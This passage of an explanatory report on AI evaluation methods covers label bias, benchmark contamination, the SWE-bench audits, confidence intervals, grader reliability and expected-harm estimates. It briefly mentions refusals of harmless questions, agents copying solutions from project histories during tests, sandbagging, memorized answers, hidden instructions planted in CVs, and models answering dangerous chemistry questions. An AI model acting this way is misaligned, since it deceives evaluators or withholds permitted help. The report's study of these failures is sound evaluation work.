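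Suppose 70% of the suitable applications are in English and 30% in Spanish, and the system finds 85% of the English ones but only 60% of the Spanish ones. Its real sensitivity is 77.5% (0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 60%), but an English-only test would give 85%. This mistake would be easy to make, since Eriksson and colleagues report that safety evaluations use English almost exclusively. A tester may include equal numbers of both to get a reliable figure for each language. The plain average is then 72.5%, which is too low, so the tester has to weight each language's result by its real share of suitable applications.

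An existing benchmark can sometimes fill part of a gap. For example, the catalogue in NIST's Metrology Center lists BELEBELE, a reading test in 122 language variants. It would help show whether the model understands Spanish, but not how the system ranks Spanish-speaking applicants.

### Labels and the people who made them

A label is the answer recorded as correct for a test item. The employer already has thousands of possible labels, because its files show whom recruiters invited to interview. These labels cost nothing, but they repeat any mistakes the recruiters made.

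Suppose 500 suitable men and 500 suitable women applied in the past, and recruiters invited 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The system, which learned from similar decisions, selects 95% of the suitable people whom recruiters invited and 10% of those they overlooked, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected among those invited | 285 of 300 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 1.00 |
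| Selected among all suitable people | 305 of 500 (61%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 0.72 |

If the employer uses past invitations as labels, the 300 overlooked women count as unsuitable and the system gets a perfect ratio. Adding more years of data wouldn't help, because the new labels would have the same bias.

Random mistakes distort scores differently. Suppose a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong, and the wrong labels have nothing to do with the system's own errors. A system with a true accuracy of a then gets:

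measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect system scores 90%, a system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%. The errors make good systems look worse than they are and shrink a five-point difference to four. Biased labels are more dangerous because they can raise a score, and a provider has no reason to complain about a score that is too high.

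Many labels come from crowdworkers or from websites such as Reddit, and may lack expert input. For high-risk systems, the data rules in Article 10 of the EU AI Act cover labelling, while Article 11 and Annex IV require providers to describe their labelling procedures in the technical documentation. A customer can ask the provider for that description. The usual way to check labels is to have two qualified people label the same items independently. Frequent disagreement often means that the definition is vague. But agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two recruiters who both distrust employment gaps will agree. The employer can test for this bias by giving its labellers pairs of applications that are identical except for an employment gap.

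Even with correct labels, a test dataset can give misleading results if its items contain unintended clues to the answer. Eriksson and colleagues describe software that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance dropped by more than 20%. The software was therefore least useful for patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

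### How answers leak into training data

Developers train language models on so much public text that a test posted online can end up in the training data by accident. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions correctly, but 20% of the test was in its training data and it gets 95% of those questions right. It would score 67% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95%), which is higher than the score of a better model that had seen none of the test and got 65%.

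Evaluators can detect contamination by comparing a model's performance on test items from before and after its training data ends. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added later. Codeforces had rated all of these problems as easy, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the result.

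Searching the training data for test items is more direct, but usually only the developer can do it. Of 30 models in an October 2024 study, only 9 came with a report of such overlap. Outsiders can instead ask a model to recite the test. Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files. Developers can use it to filter the files out, and a model that can reproduce it has probably been trained on them. A model that can't recite an item may still have learned from it, so this method gives only a minimum estimate of the overlap.

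### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Faulty answer keys and leaked answers affected SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of AI programming. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests taken from the developers' solution. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

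By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail.
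- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the task didn't ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply only to the 138 difficult problems. About 82 of them are faulty, which is 16% of the full set of 500. If nobody could solve the faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, which the leading models had nearly reached. The true ceiling could be somewhat higher, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model might occasionally guess the right function name. The audit also left out the other 362 problems, so it would have missed most tests that were too lenient.

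Leaked answers partly hid these faults. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software that the task involved.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI also checked that it hadn't given too much away. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how many tasks each model had reproduced. The examples prove that the models had seen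 some of the tasks in training, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores.

A test that is too narrow lowers the score of a model that was not trained on the answer, while a model that has memorized the answer may pass, so the faulty tasks had partly become tests of memorization. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but it published the tasks and model outputs behind its examples, so others can check them.

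### Faults in the replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. A few months later it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

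The reviewers found tests that were too strict, tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, instructions that left out requirements, and instructions that were misleading. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. An organisation that lets AI check its test set should therefore still have people read some of it.

The high scores alone should have raised suspicion. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. It may have guessed or memorized the unstated details, or submitted an incomplete fix that passed a weak test.

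Agents can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Testers can remove such records beforehand if they anticipate the problem.

### Scores that no longer separate systems

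A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the models of interest, often because they all score near the maximum. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly or very highly saturated. Choosing a new benchmark does not reliably avoid the problem, since the rate was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old, compared with 54.5% among those more than five years old.

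How much this matters depends on what the test is for. If four hiring systems all score between 96% and 97%, the employer can't use the test to choose between them, but could still use it to reject a fifth system that scores 70%.

Evaluators can sometimes still learn from a saturated benchmark by examining its tasks individually. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a set of statistical methods, to estimate how hard each task is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Many tasks no longer gave useful information, but others did, and recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks.

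### Documentation and maintenance

The last and usually quickest check covers the licence and documentation. The licence has to permit the employer's commercial use. The documentation should explain where the items came from and what the dataset doesn't cover. Version numbers and a contact person suggest that someone corrects mistakes.

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, made the first systematic attempt to grade benchmarks on such points. They derived 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The criteria cover four stages:

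- design, such as whether the developers define the concept and involve experts
- implementation, such as whether the scoring code works
- documentation, such as whether the developers discuss limitations
- maintenance, such as whether users can report faults

At least two of the paper's authors reviewed each of the 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. Eriksson and colleagues highlight the findings that only four benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the published results and that no more than ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance.

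Reuel and colleagues turned their assessment into a website they could keep updating and a checklist for developers. Later work has looked more closely at the contents of benchmarks. The 2025 review of 445 benchmarks examined their construct validity, and OpenAI's audits examined individual tasks. This was necessary because a well-documented benchmark can still contain faulty items. BetterBench's criteria include whether developers have validated their automatic scoring, but its reviewers relied on what the developers had published. Three experts had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, which would have impressed a reviewer, but many of the tests were still wrong.

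Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own name, sort the wider criticism into nine problems:

1. Developers collect, label and document data poorly.
2. Many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to measure.
3. Developers neglect the social context, so it is often unclear who should use the results and how.
4. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range, mainly text and mainly in English, and test a model only once.
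5. Companies use scores for marketing, which gives them little reason to look for faults.
6. Developers can game the tests through contamination, selective reporting or "sandbagging", which means making a model underperform on purpose.
7. Researchers adopt benchmarks because others cite them, whether or not they are suitable.
8. AI improves so fast that benchmarks become saturated or out of date.
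9. Nobody can write test items for risks that nobody has foreseen.

The researchers found their sources by following citations from well-known critical papers, so their list is a good guide to what experts complain about but doesn't show how common each problem is. They conclude that benchmarks can't yet be the main basis for the assurances policymakers want, and call for a standard way of judging which benchmarks to trust. Software buyers can easily overlook the seventh problem, because a provider can make a famous benchmark sound like the obvious choice.

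### Adopt, adapt or build

Adopting an existing dataset makes sense if it matches the population the system will be used on and passes the other checks. This is the cheapest option and allows comparison with published results. If the dataset has fixable faults, the evaluator can adapt it by dropping broken items or adding a missing language. Scores on the adapted dataset aren't comparable with published ones, so the evaluator has to retest every competing system. If no existing dataset is close enough, the evaluator has to build one.

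The invented employer will probably have to build its own, because no public dataset contains its jobs and applicants. It can use its old applications if it ignores the old decisions:

1. The employer draws applications at random for each type of job and each language, including those from people it rejected.
2. It deletes the recruiters' notes and decisions from the files.
3. It removes duplicates, and any applications that the provider has used for training or corrections.
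4. Two recruiters judge each application against the written definition of suitability, without consulting each other. A third settles disagreements.
5. Someone outside the recruitment team checks a sample of the judgements.
6. The employer records who judged the applications and which groups or jobs are missing, then stores the set where the provider can't read it.

The measurement plan requires 1,000 suitable applications. If about one applicant in ten is suitable, the recruiters have to label about 10,000. Two recruiters who each spend five minutes on every application would need about 1,700 hours in total, or roughly a year's work for one person. A smaller set may be enough, depending on how small a difference the employer needs to detect.

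The employer can also save time by first removing people who lack a formal requirement, such as a nursing licence, because that check leaves little room for bias. Removing everyone its recruiters once rejected would save even more time but bring back the bias the employer is trying to avoid.

### Public, private and renewed tests

A test's owner also has to decide who may see it.

| Test set | Main advantage | Main drawback | Example |
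|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can inspect the items and repeat the test | Items leak into training data | SWE-bench Verified |
| Private | Models are unlikely to have seen the items | Outsiders can't look for mistakes | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark |
| Regularly renewed | Items can be newer than the models' training data | Scores from different dates are hard to compare | LiveBench, which draws on recent sources |

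Some benchmarks combine these approaches. ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, has public tasks for practice and private ones for official results. Scale Labs took 405 tasks from research published after 31 March 2025 for SciPredict, which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments. The training data of a model trained before that date can't include those results, but a newer model's may, so the dataset protects against fewer models over time unless someone adds new tasks.

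In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which runs models on outsiders' private datasets in a closed environment. NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results from a single model, though NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually. In its *FAQs*, NIST cautions against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The programme can't yet help an employer choose hiring software, but the employer could copy the arrangement by having a neutral party run the provider's system on job applications the employer has kept private.

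DualChem shows the drawbacks of secrecy more clearly. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, NIST's centre for advanced AI, to test how models handle chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harmful purposes. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. More than 30 models scored about 50% on average, and the best scored about 67%. The models often recognised that a question could be dangerous but answered it anyway, and their danger ratings matched the experts' only weakly.

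Scale keeps the data private. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need tests that no model has seen. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports his argument. In chemistry, secrecy probably also matters because a public list of correct answers might help someone do harm.

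The same history supports openness. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tasks. With DualChem, outsiders can't tell whether the best model missed a third of the questions because they were hard or because some expected answers were wrong. Expert review makes mistakes less likely, but three expert reviews per problem didn't catch all the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Scale also builds evaluations for governments as a business, which is another reason to want an independent check.

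A test's owner can keep it secret from the companies that train models and still let independent experts read the whole set under a confidentiality agreement. The owner could also publish a few sample items with the error rate the experts found, and release the rest when it retires the test. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but for a test that informs government decisions, a small risk of leaks seems better than an answer key that only its makers have checked.

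The invented employer could do the same with an outside auditor, after removing names and other personal details from the applications. It should also limit how often the provider may test its system, because a provider that sees the score each time can gradually fit the system to the private applications without reading them.

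## Sampling error, repeated runs and unreliable graders

Even a private, carefully labelled test set contains only some of the applications the hypothetical employer will receive. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and a second run on the same sample, or different recruiters judging it, might have done so too. The employer has to allow for this variation before comparing a score with a threshold.

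### How many applicants a threshold needs

Suppose the employer adopts the strict reading of the EU AI Act's "probabilistic thresholds" and applies it to sensitivity, the share of suitable applicants that the system selects. The employer then requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 75%. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

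| Suitable applicants tested | Selected | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% | Fails |
| 400 | 320 | 80% | 76% to 84% | Passes |

These are Wilson intervals. For a measured share p from n cases, with z = 1.96, the two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Many evaluators use the simpler interval p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). The theorem applies to averages of many independent results, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that AI evaluations rarely have enough of them. If a system selected all 20 suitable applicants, the simpler interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

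Only suitable applicants count towards n. If 10% of applicants are suitable, the recruiters have to label about 4,000 applications to find 400 suitable applicants. In group B, where 7% are suitable, they would have to label about 5,700 applications from that group alone to find 400.

Even then, a good system could fail by chance. With 400 suitable applicants, a system has to select at least 317 to pass, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% would do so only about two times in three. Raising its chance of passing to 90% would take about 740 suitable applicants, or 7,400 applications. The employer should work out how many applications it needs before it pays anyone to label them.

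### When a test finds no failures

Suppose testers hide an instruction to the model in 1,000 CVs, and it never gets a CV onto the recruiters' list. The attack could still work about 0.3% of the time, in which case about 30 of every 10,000 applicants who tried it would succeed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 1,000 unsuccessful attempts in a row is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. More generally, if a system doesn't fail in n trials and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

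*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, still allows a harm rate of about 0.57%, so it is useful evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. If a company claims to have halved a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. For a claimed cut from 0.1% to 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

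Lowering the upper limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials. Kaur instead suggests looking for attacks that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model. This method requires knowing those two percentages, which is difficult.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If all 1,000 CVs contained the same hidden sentence, the test would show that this sentence doesn't work, but an applicant might write a different one that does.

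### A fixed benchmark and the wider population of items

The employer wants to know how the system will treat future applicants, but a benchmark score measures how it performed on the test items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate quantity for each purpose. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of items, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the similar items that could have been in the set.

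Suppose a model answers each of 200 items 10 times. Its chance of success varies from item to item, with a variance of 0.12. Its answers to the same item also vary from run to run, with an average variance of 0.08. The standard errors, which measure the typical chance error in each estimate, are:

- for the fixed benchmark, √(0.08 / (200 × 10)) = 0.6 percentage points
- for the wider population, √(0.12 / 200 + 0.08 / (200 × 10)) = 2.5 percentage points

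A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 72% is accurate to within about 1.2 points for these 200 items and 5 points for the population. Increasing the runs per item from 10 to 100 would still leave the standard error for the population at 2.5 points. Collecting the same number of answers, 2,000, from 2,000 different items would reduce it to 1.0. An evaluator who wants to generalise should therefore usually spend money on new items before extra runs.

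Keller and colleagues also estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a kind of statistical model that is common in other fields. Its standard form, for language model j and item i, is:

log(p<sub>ij</sub> / (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)) = a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>, where b<sub>i</sub> ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here p<sub>ij</sub> is the chance of a correct answer, a<sub>j</sub> is the language model's ability, and b<sub>i</sub> is how easy the item is. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The GLMM treats the items' easiness values as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread, σ, from the data. A language model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on a typical item (b = 0) and a 35% chance on a hard one (b = −2). Averaging its chances over the whole curve gives its generalised accuracy.

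The study evaluated 22 language models on BIG-Bench Hard, Global-MMLU Lite and GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions. For generalised accuracy, the GLMM gave similar scores to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not in the wider population of questions. A buyer who saw only the fixed-benchmark intervals could pay more for an advantage that might disappear with new questions.

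A GLMM can also separate differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one on whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, their accuracy varied more from question to question, but they gave different answers to the same question less often. Work on particular hard questions would therefore help them more on that task.

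The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but it is harder to check whether the items resemble a random sample of the population. If the employer's test set had no Spanish applications, the GLMM would give a precise estimate for the wrong population.

### Succeeding every time

A system that succeeds in 95% of runs will succeed in all of eight independent runs only 66% of the time (0.95<sup>8</sup>). Repeated runs are the only way to tell such a system from one that always fails on the same 5% of tasks, a distinction that Princeton University researchers drew in their comments to NIST. In the invented example, a suitable applicant near the cut-off might reach the recruiters' list in one run and miss it in the next with the same application.

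*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the full study behind those comments, now with 15 models released up to mid-2026. Agents attempted each task five times on two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the share of successful runs on each task, p, and averaged (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that always fails every task would be perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

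Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months of releases but barely on GAIA. The study used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and cut one benchmark to 26 tasks because of faulty grading. The researchers also set output randomness to zero where they could, so the models may be less consistent in ordinary use.

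Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that newer models do much better on short questions. Their benchmark has 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. They ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools, and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

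| Model | One answer correct | Same question correct four times | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly changed its answers between runs. If its errors had been independent, its score for four correct answers would have been about 91%, so multiplying its single-run accuracy by itself would have greatly understated its consistency. Its strict score is lower mainly because it failed some versions of a question but not others. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from prompts a model never got right and half from answers that changed between runs. Refusals of harmless questions accounted for 4.4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall.

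The employer could borrow the idea of families by testing several versions of the same CV, with the sections reordered or the wording slightly changed. It should also test at the reasoning effort it will use. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell to 63.1%, although it still got at least one answer right in nearly every family.

These scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models got wrong. No human figure is comparable to the 92.4%. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they didn't answer the variants or repeat the test. The results are better evidence that single-run scores can hide large differences between models than that models are less reliable than people.

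### Human and model graders

A program can check whether a sum is right, but many answers need a person or a language model to grade them. The usual check on graders is how often two of them agree, and this can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose two recruiters judge 1,000 applications and each finds 100 suitable. They agree on 60 suitable people and 860 unsuitable ones, so their agreement is 92%. But if each had picked 100 people at random, they would still have agreed about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

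κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case, κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two recruiters each reject 40 of the 100 people the other considers suitable, so κ describes their agreement better than the raw figure of 0.92.

For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 language models acting as graders. On MT-Bench, where graders choose the better of two answers, agreement with people was about 85%, but kappa was only about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because with three equally common labels (first answer, second answer or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The researchers left ties out of the agreement figure but apparently not out of kappa, so the two numbers seem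 to cover different items.

They found clearer evidence of bias in two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, which almost always repeated their own verdicts but favoured answers in one position. Qwen chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time when the order of the answers was balanced. Swapping the order would expose this bias, but running the grader again would not. A grader also needs to be checked on the task it will be used for, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench and twentieth on another benchmark.

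If people grade a sample of the same answers, evaluators can measure a model grader's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the share of correct answers that the grader passes and q<sub>0</sub> the share of incorrect answers that it fails. Then:

true score = (raw score + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)

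With q<sub>1</sub> at 90% and q<sub>0</sub> at 70%, a system that is right 50% of the time gets a raw score of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The grader overstates the weaker system's score, understates the stronger one's and shrinks the difference between them from 40 points to 24. The formula recovers the true scores, but estimating q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub> from a sample of human grades adds uncertainty. If people grade 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the 95% interval around the corrected 50% runs from about 41% to 59%, however many answers the model grades. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 640 human grades.

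*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can also go badly wrong. The formula divides by q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1, which is close to zero for a poor grader, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. The correction can also mislead evaluators who measure the grader's errors on one system and reuse them for another. In a test with biology questions, one grader's divisor was 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from the other. Using the same correction for both models in such a case produced a confident result that favoured the wrong one.

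The same could happen with groups of applicants. If a model grader overlooked suitable women more often than suitable men, applying a single correction to everyone would leave that bias in the ratio between the two groups. The employer would need human-graded samples of both groups.

Checking only the answers marked wrong isn't enough either. Kelly and colleagues had a second company's model review the answers that their grader had rejected, and it considered about 3% of them possibly correct. This suggests that the grader rarely rejected good answers. But the review did not cover the answers that the grader had accepted, so it could not detect wrong ones among them.

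### Do grading errors compound?

Agents are harder to grade because language models may write the tasks, play the user and judge the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that errors at these stages multiply. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that the validity of the whole evaluation is at most their product:

V<sub>total</sub> ≤ V<sub>tasks</sub> × V<sub>simulated users</sub> × V<sub>grading</sub>

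If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The result may be worse if the same company's models handle all three stages, because they may share biases that the separate estimates miss.

There is good evidence of errors at each stage. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. On its retail tasks, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion may be different in the field as a whole.

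The multiplication is much less certain. Caban presents it as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and could not calculate the total for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. Most of these set-ups grade with a fixed rule, so there is no second grader whose scores could differ. A fixed rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, as when a program that looks for the word "Paris" passes the answer "Paris is not the capital".

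The three quantities also measure different things. A kappa of 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of a grader's verdicts are correct, so multiplying kappa by a share of valid tasks gives a number that is hard to interpret. Errors can also partly cancel, as when a lenient grader offsets unfairly difficult tasks. Reynolds's warning about combining results from mismatched studies applies here. Evaluators can use Caban's three stages as a checklist, but they can estimate the total error better by having people grade a sample of complete runs with real users.

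Caban also proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for grading that decides whether a system is released. Alpha is a measure of agreement related to kappa, and it can handle more than two graders and missing grades. The two measures are usually close for two graders and a yes-or-no label, so the recruiters' kappa of 0.56 would fall well short. The employer should clarify its definition of suitability before it labels thousands of applications.

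### Multiple comparisons and selective reporting

The more comparisons an evaluator makes, the more likely one of them is to look important by chance. If a system treats all groups alike and the employer makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>).

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten must meet a 0.5% threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It uses each comparison's p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The evaluator sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.5%, and reports the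 comparisons up to and including that one as findings. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this method to its main tests and labels the others exploratory.

Both corrections make real differences harder to detect. This is a problem when the employer is looking for discrimination, because missing a disparity harms applicants, which is worse than having to run another test after a false alarm. The employer could treat any gap that appears before correction as a reason to collect more data, then apply the correction before drawing a conclusion.

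No correction is necessary when the system has to pass in every group, because each additional group gives it another chance to fail. With 400 suitable applicants from each of two groups and a true sensitivity of 80% in both, the system would pass the 75% requirement in both only about 45% of the time. The employer should then use larger samples rather than loosen the threshold.

Choosing the best of several results creates the opposite problem. If a provider tests ten versions on separate samples, and each has a true sensitivity of exactly 75%, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a method for a similar problem, choosing among rules for releasing an AI system's answers without human review. Experts grade a pilot set of answers, and the evaluator tests all the candidate rules together, then picks the approved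 rule that automates the most work. The method limits the probability of choosing a rule whose error rate is too high.

Evaluators can also generate extra results without building new versions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the grader. A provider that tried several combinations of these and published only the best result could mislead its customers even if every published figure was correct. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many combinations the provider tried, so the employer should ask for that number.

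## Measuring effects on people

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't show how many people the failures will hurt. That also depends on how often people use the system, what they do with a bad output, and how serious the consequences are.

### The arithmetic of expected harm

A simple estimate multiplies four factors:

expected harm = uses × probability of a hazardous output × probability that a hazardous output leads to harm × severity

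Suppose people use a health chatbot a million times a year. It gives dangerous advice in 0.2% of uses, and 1% of those cases end in an injury. That makes 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 20 injuries a year. If each injured person loses an average of 15 days of normal life, the expected harm is 300 days a year.

A benchmark helps estimate only the second factor, the 0.2%, and only if its questions resemble the ones users ask. The third factor is often much less certain. If it could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the chatbot might cause from 2 to 200 injuries a year, and a more precise benchmark would not narrow that range.

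The third factor also has to apply to the people who receive the dangerous advice, who may not be typical users. Suppose one use in ten comes from someone who is seriously ill and describes the symptoms badly. The chatbot gives these users dangerous advice 1.1% of the time, and such advice would injure 5.5% of them. For everyone else, the figures are 0.1% and 0.5%. The averages across all uses are still 0.2% and 1%, and multiplying them would predict 20 injuries, but the total is now 65, about 60 of them in the seriously ill group.

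In the invented hiring example, the third factor is close to 1 because applicants never see their ranking and so can't correct it. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot, by contrast, can ignore it or ask a doctor. The screening system missed 200 suitable people among 10,000 applicants, a hazardous output in 2% of uses. If recruiters opened 10 of those 200 applications anyway and invited the applicants, the other 190 people would still lose their chance.

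However, the recruiters missed 300 suitable people when they worked by hand, so not all of the 190 lost out because of the software. To measure a system's effect, an evaluator also has to estimate what would happen without it.

### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's programme for studying AI in use is called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe its pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. ARIA tests each application at three levels:

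- In model testing, evaluators give the application a fixed list of prompts.
- In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire.

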